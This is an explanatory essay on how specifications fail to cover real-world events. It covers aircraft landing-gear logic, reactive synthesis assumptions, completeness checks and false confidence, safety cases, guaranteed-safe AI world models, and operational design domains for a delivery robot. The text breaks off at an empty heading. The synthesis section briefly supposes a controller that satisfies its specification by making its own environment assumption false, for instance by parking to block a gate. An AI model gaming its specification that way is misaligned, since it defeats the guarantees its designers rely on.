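The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down first, 770 meters along a 2,800-meter runway. The crew believed that both sides were down and set the reverser levers to full. The left gear touched down at 1,525 meters, nine seconds after the right. The aircraft had by then covered about 410 meters since the levers reached full, with its reversers and spoilers locked and no way for the crew to override the lock. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at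 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

Let L and R now mean that the left and right shock absorbers are compressed. The reversers unlock if L ∧ R and stay locked if ¬(L ∧ R). Joining these conditions with "or" gives a tautology, so the logic passes the completeness check. L and R have four possible combinations of truth values, and the reversers stay locked in three of them. They therefore stayed locked on an aircraft with only its right wheels on a wet runway at 150 knots, just as they would on one cruising at 33,000 feet.

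The lock was also partly circular. The left shock absorber didn't compress because the wings were still producing lift, and the spoilers that would have destroyed that lift couldn't extend until the left gear was down.

The investigators blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions, not the logic. The pilots had landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit, when they could still have broken off the landing and gone around. The investigators also found that the crew's actions were affected by the design, which limited the use of the brakes, and by a lack of information in the operating manual about how much runway a faster landing needs. Water on the runway lengthened the stop too. The accident shows that a two-way division can be exhaustive and still put an important case in the wrong half, but because other factors contributed, it doesn't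 show that a third category, "one main gear down", would have saved the aircraft. Naming that category would at least have forced the designers to choose a response for it, such as extending the spoilers partway.

The same two categories appear elsewhere on the A320. In an article about an April 2022 event at Copenhagen, Airbus explains that when pilots move the thrust levers out of reverse, each engine's control unit computes a "ground" or "flight" status from the compression of the left and right landing gear.

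### Controllers that come with a proof

In *reactive synthesis*, engineers write down what the machine should achieve, and an algorithm computes the responses they would otherwise write themselves. The resulting controller is correct by construction, so nobody has to check its table afterward for missing cases. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, applied the idea to robots that search an area or avoid collisions. Their guarantee holds for "a class of admissible environments", which the user has to specify.

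A widely used format is GR(1), short for *generalized reactivity of rank 1*. A specification in this format is an implication from assumptions about the environment to guarantees about the system. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", one for the delivery robot could look like this:

□◇(gate open) → [ □(parcel loaded → ◇ delivered) ∧ □¬(moving ∧ lid open) ]

In words, if the gate on the route always opens again eventually, the robot eventually delivers every parcel it loads, and it never moves with its lid open. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou et al., 2025) explains how the algorithm finds a controller. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, making only moves that the assumptions permit, and the robot chooses the actions. The algorithm finds the positions from which the robot can always win. If these include the starting positions, the specification is *realizable*,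 and the algorithm extracts the winning moves as a finite state machine. Otherwise it can produce a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to defeat any controller.

Many useful tasks are impossible without assumptions. If the gate may stay locked forever, no controller can guarantee a delivery on the other side. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites the UK Highway Code rule that drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. This rule is hard to specify without assuming limits on what the other drivers might do, and when one of them breaks those limits, the safety of the whole system is in question again.

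An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If someone locks the gate for good, the robot above satisfies its specification whatever it does, even if it drives around with its lid open. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, write that after an assumption fails, the controller "may produce arbitrary behaviour". The controller may still behave well, but the proof no longer rules anything out.

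An *arbiter* is a circuit that decides which of two components may use a shared connection on a chip. One example specification assumes that the arbiter is never switched off and has four guarantees. Each component's requests eventually succeed (one guarantee per component), the two never have access at the same time, and neither has access while the arbiter is off. If a user switches it off even for a moment, all four guarantees lapse, including the one against simultaneous access, which the arbiter could have kept without help from the environment.

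A controller could even satisfy the implication by making its own assumption false. The delivery robot might park where it keeps the gate from opening, and the specification would then no longer require a delivery. Meng and colleagues point to work on *cooperative* synthesis, which produces controllers that don't actively violate their assumptions.

Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a controller possible, rather than to describe the place where it will work. The arbiter's assumption, for example, was added to make the specification realizable. Heimdahl and Leveson's Airborne-or-On-Ground fact arose under a similar pressure. In both cases, an engineer removes an error message by adding a statement about the world. That statement may well be true, but the tool would also have accepted a false one.

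The claim to external completeness can also enter later, in the *assurance case*, the structured argument that a company makes for the safety of its product. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate the addition of proofs to such arguments. To introduce the notation, they reproduce a sample argument that addresses each identified hazard in turn and assumes that "All hazards have been identified." Proofs can support the other branches of the argument, but they can't establish that assumption.

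### Robots that notice a broken assumption

A controller with written assumptions can compare them with what happens. In *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014) built recovery transitions into the controller so that, where possible, the robot can keep making progress toward its goals after an assumption fails. They also had the robot start with a set of candidate assumptions and update that set whenever an observation contradicted one.

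For the delivery robot, a candidate assumption might be that nobody opens the lid during a trip. If a child opens it, the robot drops or loosens that assumption, and the algorithm looks for a controller that can still deliver parcels when lids sometimes open. If there is none, a person has to step in, which is why *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations* (2024) describes Wong and colleagues' method as semi-automatic.

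Meng and colleagues define a violation as a combination of the inputs before an action, the action, and inputs afterward that an assumption had ruled out. In one of their examples, a robot carries a cup between two tables in a workshop. One assumption is that the cup can become full or empty only while on a table, and the robot must never bring an empty cup into a certain area. The cup becomes empty on the way there. The repair is a new skill that takes the robot back. The robot then puts the cup down at the loading table, waits for someone to fill it, and continues.

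Finding such repairs by formal methods alone takes too much computation when the robot has many possible states. Meng and colleagues therefore had language models propose new skills and used formal methods to check each proposal. If a proposal failed, the system described the failure in ordinary language and prompted the language model to try again. They demonstrated this on 12 violations. Within the formal model, the check makes it safe to use proposals from an unreliable source, but Meng and colleagues note that the guarantees from synthesis hold "assuming the abstraction matches the physical world".

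This approach can catch some events that have no name. Suppose the specification includes the assumption that the delivery robot reaches the next lamppost when it drives there. If someone has lifted the robot off the ground, driving doesn't move it, which breaks the assumption. Comparing the expected result with the actual one would also catch a robot spinning its wheels on ice or caught on a fence. The designers didn't have to list these events, because they described the normal result of an action instead.

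The comparison still uses only the variables in the specification. Georgescu and colleagues define a record of the system's behavior as a sequence of true-or-false values for a fixed, finite set of variables. If an event changes none of these values, the record is the same as it would be without the event.

Some assumptions can't visibly fail. "The lid stays shut" becomes false as soon as the lid opens, but there is never a moment when "the gate eventually opens" is shown to be false, because the gate might still open later. Meng and colleagues' definition of a violation therefore covers only assumptions about what holds at every step. A robot in front of a gate that someone has welded shut could wait until its battery ran out without registering a violation. Engineers can deal with this by setting a deadline, like the timeout in the 1991 criteria.

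Repairs can go wrong too. An earlier automatic method, which Georgescu and colleagues tried to improve on, repaired the arbiter by weakening two formulas to "true". This removed the assumption that the arbiter is never switched off and the guarantee that nobody gets access while it is off. The new specification was realizable and matched what had happened, but the controller now ignored the off switch.

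Georgescu and colleagues searched a wider range of repairs. For the arbiter, one repair replaced "never switched off" (□a) with "always switched on again eventually" (□◇a) and kept all four guarantees. In every case study, they found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees. This seems clearly better than deleting a safety rule. But the new assumption is one of those that no observation can contradict, even if a user switches the arbiter off for good and requests wait forever.

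*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), set out four goals for dealing with assumptions and argued that each method proposed by then fell short in at least one respect. Later methods recover from more kinds of failure, but they still need someone to choose the variables and decide which guarantees matter most.

### An empty catch-all case passes

A much cheaper way to pass a completeness check is to add a catch-all case and put nothing useful in it. Consider a robot with this specification:

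| State | Anything happens | Nothing happens for half a second |
|---|---|---|
| On | Carry on | Carry on |

A specification meets all three robustness criteria if it has a transition for every input, its conditions cover every case, and it has a timeout. A specification for a system that does nothing in response to any input can also meet them.

In the SCR tables that Bharadwaj and Heitmeyer describe, some variables change only in response to particular events and keep their old values if none of the listed conditions is true. This rule is sensible because most events are irrelevant to most variables, but it treats a forgotten event the same as an irrelevant one. Ringert and colleagues' language also allows a state machine to count as complete even if it never mentions some of its inputs, which it then ignores.

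As an alternative, Ringert and colleagues' language lets engineers leave the gap open by declaring a state machine incomplete. The transitions then specify only what the robot must do, and anything else remains undecided until someone refines the design. A robot can't run on an undecided response, so someone must eventually choose one, but until then a checker can find the gap.

Engineers who want a catch-all case can still get some of this benefit by running the check before they add it. In the numerical version of the battery rule, this check would show that a robot with 17% charge has no instruction, and the author could move one of the two thresholds. If the table already ended with "in all other cases, drive on", the check would pass, and the robot would set off on a trip it might not have enough charge to finish.

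## Whether completeness checks create false confidence

A completeness check can give a correct result and still do harm if people relax when they see it. The charge against such checks runs as follows:

1. People who hear that a specification is complete believe that it covers everything relevant that can happen, although the check only established that every listed event has a response.
2. A list draws their attention to its entries and away from whatever it omits.
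3. After a passed check, they therefore look less hard for missing events than they would have without one.

The conclusion is harder to establish than the premises because it requires comparing what reviewers overlook with and without the check. Reviewers who overlook fire hoses after a check passes might have overlooked them anyway.

### Fault trees with missing branches

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounts the best-known evidence that people overlook what a list omits, a 1978 experiment by the same three psychologists. They showed college students a *fault tree*, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief, plus a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of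 every 100 such failures each branch caused.

Two groups saw trees with three branches missing. Their instructions warned that the categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. If they had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the probability of those branches to "all other problems". The fourth column below shows the probability that category would then have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree. The last column shows how much of the missing branches' probability the two groups actually moved.

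| Group | Missing branches | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been | Part moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. The last column suggests they did slightly better than that, though the groups were small and the mechanics still failed to reassign more than half of the missing probability.

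The 29 students answered almost exactly as if the missing causes didn't exist. If we delete those three branches from the full-tree answers and scale the rest up to 100%, the battery's share is 43%, fuel's is 32%, the engine's is 12% and that of "all other problems" is 13%. The students gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%.

In a second study, which replicated the effect, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. Slovic and colleagues add that deleting large sections of the diagram had little effect on how complete people judged it to be. This supports the first premise only indirectly, because nobody had told these people that the diagram was complete.

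Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which would have different implications for someone reviewing the delivery robot's table:

- *Availability*: People don't think of causes that they can't see. The reviewer never thinks of a fire hose.
- *Ambiguity*: People think of the missing causes but count them under the remaining branches. The reviewer files the hose under "obstacle ahead", which is reasonable, although the robot's software may not do the same.
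- *Credibility*: People trust whoever drew the diagram to have included anything important. The reviewer assumes that a competent engineer would have added a column for hoses if they mattered.

Forgetting alone may not explain the 1978 figures. If the 26 students had simply forgotten the missing branches, each remaining branch's share should have grown about 2.1 times. But ignition's share grew 2.4 times and mischief's only 1.4 times, perhaps because some students counted a flat battery as an ignition problem.

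The experiment tested lists rather than completeness checks, so whether its result applies to checks depends on the cause. If the cause is availability, the list itself creates the false confidence, and it is unclear why a passed check would add to it. If the cause is credibility, a passed check would probably increase false confidence, because it gives people another reason to trust the author.

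Leveson cites experiments that suggest an incomplete list can be worse than none. People given an incomplete representation of a problem did worse than people given no representation. Those with the incomplete one tended to treat it as comprehensive and failed to consider important factors that the experimenters had deliberately left out. This happened to novices and also to experts, who could be expected to know about those factors.

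A reviewer needs the robot's table because the robot runs on it. But before she looks at the table, she can list what might happen on a sidewalk, and then compare her list with the table.

The fault-tree experiment also supports the defense of completeness checks. People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the failures to the same three branches that the other group nearly ignored. Adding a branch therefore made people consider a cause they would otherwise have overlooked, and completeness checks often lead engineers to add entries. For example, the timeout column in the robot's table makes a reviewer think about what happens when the camera stops sending data.

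### Checks that make people look

Another argument for completeness checks is that they have exposed omissions, such as those in the requirements for TCAS II. Leveson's completeness criteria exposed one in her own specification of a switch that turns on a device when an aircraft descends past a certain altitude. She had used a single set of modes to record both whether the switch was starting up, operating or faulty and whether someone had inhibited it. Because a switch can be operating and inhibited at the same time, she split the modes into two sets.

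Leveson then designed a specification language, SpecTRM-RL, that builds many of the criteria into its forms. Each command the software can send has a form with entries such as how soon the command must take effect, how the software will detect that it worked, and which other command reverses it. The engineer must fill in each entry or mark it as not applicable. Later readers can then tell a deliberate omission from a forgotten one, which they can't do with an ordinary list.

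The language also requires every variable that describes the controlled equipment to include "unknown" among its possible values and to start with that value. Leveson writes that many accidents have happened because software assumed that nothing had changed while the computer was idle. Under this rule, the delivery robot's software would have to treat the lid's position as unknown after a restart until a sensor reported it.

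Requirements like these direct attention to what the software doesn't know, the opposite of what critics fear. Still, Leveson noted in 2000 that nobody had experimentally validated the common suggestion that merely writing a specification in a formal language will reveal its flaws. She had seen many formal specifications that left out extremely important information.

### Bugs around a proof

A mathematical proof is the strictest check that software can pass, so errors in proved software show what such a check misses. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such errors in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which had a computer-checked proof. A *distributed system* runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine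 crashes.

The team found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on a single call to the operating system to return a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one.

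Under certain conditions, two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could cause the tools to report an incorrect program as verified. Someone who relied on that report would have had false confidence in the program.

Much of this study supports the defense. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and looked specifically at the protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found no protocol bugs, but they found many when they reviewed known bugs in mature systems without proofs. The components where they did find bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The proofs thus removed one kind of error and left a small area to test. The team built testing tools for that area that can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

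The study also can't show whether the proofs made anyone careless. The developers may have neglected the connecting code because they trusted the proof, or because research prototypes rarely get much testing. Researchers could investigate this by comparing connecting code in verified and unverified systems of similar size and age. Fonseca and colleagues urge care in generalizing from three systems and 16 bugs.

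### The dispute over safety cases

Engineers who write *safety cases*, which are assurance cases arguing that a system is safe enough to use, have debated false confidence for longer. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), industries such as nuclear power and aviation use safety cases, and interest in applying them to the most advanced AI systems is growing. A safety case is broader than a completeness check, but it usually rests on the assumption that its authors have identified every important hazard.

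The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in midair over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was riddled with errors and "missed the key dangers". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The same article describes a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

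This suggests that people already believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case existed, and the safety case didn't lead them to question it. In a 2017 lecture, Haddon-Cave criticized "paper safety" and proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong.

Leveson made a more general argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and summarized it in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Her main concern is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons it is, and a reviewer of that argument is prone to the same bias. She prefers rules that prescribe specific procedures, and points out that civil aviation, which uses such rules,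 has one of the best safety records.

Peter Wilkinson defends safety cases in *Review of Leveson Paper*. He regulated offshore oil and gas in the North Sea for ten years and helped develop the safety case system there. He agrees that confirmation bias is important, but says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He thinks prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also thinks Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod, and quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that safety case regulations had helped organizations identify hazards. For some organizations, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way.

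Others on the mailing list doubted that safety cases make the bias worse. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it too. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message on the list, reports that assessors work in much the same way with or without safety cases, and that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. A critic would have to explain why reading an argument for safety biases reviewers more than going through prescribed tests. One possible reason is that reviewers who read an argument follow its author's line of thought, which they may not do when they go through a test that somebody else designed.

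Wilkinson's defense depends on regulators having enough staff to challenge the safety cases they read. Leveson reports that about 100 Norwegian specialists regulated 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A safety case that gets careful scrutiny in Norway might get very little in the United States.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are from the University of York, where researchers developed much of the safety case method. In *Safety Cases*, they reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of a project. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible and call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that the evidence is also poor for most other safety activities, because their effects are very hard to measure. Their assessment seems fair. The long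 and expensive Nimrod safety case missed the main dangers, but we don't know whether another method would have found them.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

Some AI researchers want much stronger assurances. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires three components:

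- A *world model* describes how the AI system's environment works and what the system's actions do to it.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, but it need not describe everything in the world. The level of detail depends on how people will use the system. Where feasible, the model should *overapproximate*, or allow for more than can really happen. For the delivery robot, a model could let pedestrians move in any direction at up to 10 meters per second, which would cover joggers, skateboarders and children chasing a ball without naming any of them.

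Overapproximation improves on a list of events, but it works only for the quantities in the model. The pedestrian rule doesn't help with a fallen power line. To decide whether a missing effect is relevant, someone first has to think of it, so the world model has the same problem of external completeness as the robot's table.

The problem also limits the numbers. Harm can occur while the world model is right or while it is wrong, so:

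P(harm) ≤ P(harm and the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that on at most one trip in a million, the model is right but the robot still injures someone. If the model is wrong on one trip in a thousand, the overall limit is 1,001 injuries per million trips. Making the proof ten times stricter would barely change that figure, while halving the errors in the model would nearly halve it. The limit is pessimistic because most errors in the model would injure nobody, but a reader who sees only "one in a million" could underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

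Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them. This can represent uncertainty about which model is right, but it accounts for an effect missing from one model only if somebody has written another that includes it. The probability that all the models are wrong has to be estimated from other evidence, such as the system's record in use.

One argument for the proposal is that critics can examine a written world model. They can check whether it includes power lines, and engineers can add them if they're missing. It's much harder to find out what a neural network doesn't account for.

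### How to test the charge

The fault-tree experiment changed what was on a list, and Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs, so neither tested how a passed check affects reviewers' vigilance. An experiment to test that would have to keep the list the same and change only what reviewers are told about it.

Researchers could give engineers the delivery robot's table and ten minutes to write down dangerous situations that it handles badly or leaves out. Beforehand, a separate panel would agree on ten such situations, including a fire hose and a person lifting the robot. Chance would assign each engineer to one of four groups:

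| Group | What the engineers receive |
|---|---|
| Table only | The table, with no comment |
| Passed check | The same table and the statement "This specification passed a completeness check" |
| Explained check | The same table and the statement "Every listed event has a response. Nobody has checked whether events are missing" |
| No table | A description of the robot and its route |

If completeness checks create false confidence, the "passed check" group should find fewer of the ten situations than the "table only" group. It should find more if knowing that no cell is empty lets engineers spend their time on other problems. Habli and colleagues recommend comparing rival theories about how a safety practice works in this way. The "explained check" group would show whether one honest sentence removes the effect, and the "no table" group would test Leveson's point about incomplete representations.

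The experiment could be fairly small. If engineers find four of the ten situations on average, with a standard deviation of two, then 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to three at the usual 5% significance level.

If engineers noticed fewer missing events when they used a completeness check, that wouldn't prove the check does more harm than good. Suppose a review without a check leaves three empty cells and six missing events, while a review with one leaves no empty cells and seven missing events. The check has made the engineers less vigilant but reduced the gaps from nine to seven. Whether the robot is safer depends on how dangerous the extra missing event is compared with the three empty cells.

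Real projects would be harder to study. Habli and colleagues note that companies are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice, and that projects differ too much for simple comparisons. A company could still ask its reviewers to list missing events twice, a week apart, showing half of them the result of the completeness check between rounds and the other half only after the second. It could then compare how many new events each half added in the second round.

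## Operational design domains

An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions that a system's makers designed it for, such as mapped streets, light rain and low speeds. The smaller the domain, the fewer situations the specification has to cover. A fence around a business park physically keeps unexpected things away from a delivery robot, but nobody can fence in a whole city, so companies put the limits in writing instead. Written limits don't keep anything out, so the machine also has to detect when conditions no longer match the ODD.

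### What an ODD describes

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document on driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. An ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Shakeri, 2024, *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*). These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Shakeri complains that J3016 leaves terms such as "operating condition" undefined.

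ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), adds a hierarchy of conditions and a set of rules for writing down an ODD. It mainly concerns levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, while a level 4 car needs nobody to take over within its ODD. A level 5 car could drive everywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.

The *operational domain* is the set of conditions where people use the system, whether or not its makers planned for them. ISO calls the conditions in the place of deployment the *target operational domain* and those around the vehicle at a given moment the *current operational domain*. Suppose the delivery robot's makers designed it for up to 2.5 millimeters of rain an hour, and it works in a city with occasional cloudbursts. If rain is falling at 4 millimeters an hour, the current conditions are ordinary for that city but outside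 the robot's ODD.

Comparing an ODD with a description of the place where a system will operate can reveal a mismatch before anyone deploys the system. ASAM, which develops technical standards for the car industry, gives the example of a car whose ODD excludes cyclists, fog and snow. A city where all three occur should not let that car drive itself. The comparison works only for attributes that both descriptions mention, and ISO states that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain.

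Shakeri's mathematical version shows where the limit lies. Each attribute Aᵢ has a set of possible values Dᵢ, and the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is a subset of these combinations, and an *ODD specification* is a finite set of statements that defines it. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at less than 60 km/h. There are three road types, and pedestrians are either present or absent. If speed takes whole values from 0 to 130, the operational domain has 3 × 2 × 131 = 786 combinations, and the ODD contains 60 of them.

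Shakeri defines the operational domain in words as the attributes of the physical surroundings, but the formula contains only the attributes that somebody chose to include. It therefore describes what Savage called a small world. No attribute describes water, so a flooded motorway and a dry one are the same combination in the formula.

### An ODD for the delivery robot

ISO 34503 divides conditions into three branches. *Scenery elements* stay in one place, like roads and junctions. *Environmental conditions* include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. *Dynamic elements* are the traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard is for road vehicles, but its hierarchy also works for a sidewalk robot:

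| Branch | Attribute | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped sidewalks within 2 km of the station |
| Scenery | Surface | Paved |
| Scenery | Slope | Up to 8% |
| Scenery | Junctions | Crossings with a pedestrian signal |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 2.5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Air temperature | −5 to 35 °C |
| Environment | Light | At least 10 lux |
| Environment | Connection | At least 1 megabit per second |
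| Dynamic | Traffic | Pedestrians, cyclists and pets; at most one person per 2 square meters |
| Dynamic | Robot's speed | Up to 1.4 meters per second, or 0.7 in rain |

The numbers matter because, under the ISO standard, a general attribute includes all its predefined subdivisions. If the fifth row just read "rain", a cloudburst would be inside the ODD. The last row is conditional, which the standard also allows. One of its examples is a car that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

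Engineers can derive such limits from what the hardware can do. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, start from a UN rule for automated lane keeping, which they read as requiring a car at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 meters ahead. In a simulator, a camera detected another vehicle at 204.8 meters by day but only 135 meters at night, so they excluded night driving from that car's ODD. Adding a laser scanner raised the night range to 193.4 meters, which would meet the requirement.

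### What an unlisted condition means

The robot's ODD has no entry for snow, although ISO's hierarchy has an attribute for it. Under a *restrictive* reading, an ODD lists what the system may encounter, so snow is excluded and the robot stays at its station when it snows. Under a *permissive* reading, an ODD lists what the system must avoid, and because snow is not on the list, the robot drives off.

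A harder case is a condition that the hierarchy does not name, such as a mirrored floor that a theater company lays across the sidewalk. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from Connected Places Catapult, a British center for transport innovation, considers cases like this. Under the restrictive reading, the floor is outside the ODD. This fits the SAE definition, because the makers can hardly have designed the robot specifically for something they never foresaw. Under the permissive reading, the floor's status is undefined.

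This seems to favor the restrictive reading, but software cannot enforce the difference. Connected Places Catapult imagines a vocabulary of 26 features, A to Z. A restrictive ODD allows C to Y, and a permissive one forbids A, B and Z. An engineer searching a database for test scenarios inside either ODD would use the same query, "not (A or B or Z)". A scenario with a mirrored floor would pass in both cases, because the query can exclude only named features.

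A strictly restrictive ODD would also prevent the robot from operating, because sidewalks have chalk drawings, dropped gloves and countless other things that no row mentions. To be usable, the ODD would have to allow broad categories such as "small litter". ISO's rule about subdivisions would then permit everything within those categories, though the ODD would still exclude any category it didn't list.

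The two standards allow both readings. ASAM recommends the restrictive mode for an ODD as a whole in its concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing machine-readable ODDs. It also allows the permissive mode, which can be convenient for a wide ODD. Individual statements can include or exclude things in either mode. The first official version of OpenODD (ASAM, 2025), released that April, also has rules for both inclusion and exclusion.

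ISO 34503 makes the mode of definition part of an ODD's format. It also has a permissive rule that includes everything inside a named zone unless the ODD explicitly excludes it. Because the first row of the robot's ODD names a zone, this rule includes a street fair on a mapped sidewalk. A restrictive reading would exclude the fair because no row mentions fairs. The robot's makers should therefore state which rule takes priority.

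According to the concept paper, an author has to specify only the mode and the vocabulary, so a blank ODD is valid. In permissive mode it allows everything in the vocabulary, and in restrictive mode it allows nothing. ASAM calls an ODD complete if it places every attribute in the vocabulary either inside or outside, and accepts that the vocabulary itself can never be exhaustive. This definition requires internal but not external completeness, and choosing a mode satisfies it even if nobody has considered a particular condition, such as snow.

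Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an "other" category at each level of the hierarchy. An author could then exclude unusual junctions without naming them all, though the robot would still have to recognize that a junction was unusual.

Changes to the vocabulary can also change what an existing ODD covers. If a new edition adds "household robots", a permissive ODD allows them, although nobody has designed for them. A restrictive ODD excludes them, so a search for test scenarios omits every scenario that contains one, even if the delivery robot encounters them in practice. Connected Places Catapult therefore recommends tying each ODD to a single version of the vocabulary.

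### How a system notices that it is leaving

The system detects that it has left its ODD by comparing current conditions with the ODD's limits. According to ISO, it can then start a maneuver toward a minimal risk condition (usually a stop), ask a person to take over, or continue in a reduced mode, such as at a lower speed. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher can monitor the conditions instead.

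ISO also wants the system to forecast an exit from its ODD early enough to act on it. If the delivery robot is 840 meters from its station and travels at 1.4 meters per second, the trip home takes ten minutes. A robot that turned back only when the rain passed 2.5 millimeters an hour would spend ten minutes outside its ODD, or twenty if it slowed down for the rain as the last row of its ODD requires.

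Connected Places Catapult suggests that a reasonable ODD should contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to them. A highway ODD that excluded being overtaken would fail this test, because another car could overtake at any moment. By the same standard, the robot's makers couldn't declare being picked up outside its ODD and would have to give the robot a response.

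In Shakeri's terms, a monitor checks whether every statement in the specification is true, which for the robot means checking ten rows. An event that no row mentions can't make a statement false, so the monitor reports nothing. The monitor can also miss a condition that does have a row if no sensor measures it. The robot can measure the air temperature with a thermometer, but it might have no instrument for checking that the surface ahead is still paved under a layer of leaves.

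Adding a second monitor would not remove the problem, because any monitor has its own design specification. Connected Places Catapult gives the example of an asteroid landing on a highway. No reasonable regulator would require every car to detect that as an exit from its ODD. Some risk therefore remains, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept it.

Designers can still cover some causes they haven't thought of. Connected Places Catapult notes that an ODD can describe weather by its physical properties, such as the size of raindrops, or by its effect, such as how far the sensors can see. A rule that the robot must be able to see at least ten meters ahead would also cover smoke, steam and dust. But the same weather affects sensors differently, so designers would have to set the limit for each sensor. Learned detectors of unfamiliar input go further because they don't need a named attribute.

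### A new situation with every reading in range

Suppose the police have found a suspicious package and evacuated a street. It is a dry, bright afternoon, and the temperature is 16 °C. The delivery robot has a good connection and comes around the corner on a mapped, level, paved sidewalk. The police tape hangs a meter above the ground and the robot is 60 centimeters tall, so it rolls under the tape and carries a sealed box toward the bomb squad.

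Conditions satisfy all ten rows of the ODD, and every sensor reading is correct. The software hasn't misclassified anything either, since the path is clear. The ODD limits how crowded the sidewalk may be, because crowds get in the robot's way, but it sets no minimum, so an empty street looks especially easy.

Requiring a minimum number of pedestrians would be a poor remedy, because the robot would then not operate on quiet Sunday mornings. The makers could add "police cordon" as an attribute, but they would also need software that recognizes the tape, or a data feed from the police. A restrictive reading formally excludes the cordon and ISO's rule about zones includes it, but the monitor would let the robot continue in either case.

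Two listed attributes can also combine to create a danger. At −2 °C with one millimeter of rain an hour, both readings are in range, but the rain may freeze on the sidewalk. The ODD's ten attributes form 45 pairs, and its authors wrote a joint rule for only one, rain and speed. They could exclude rain below freezing with one more conditional statement, but they would have to think of that combination first.

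### Two attempts at a longer list

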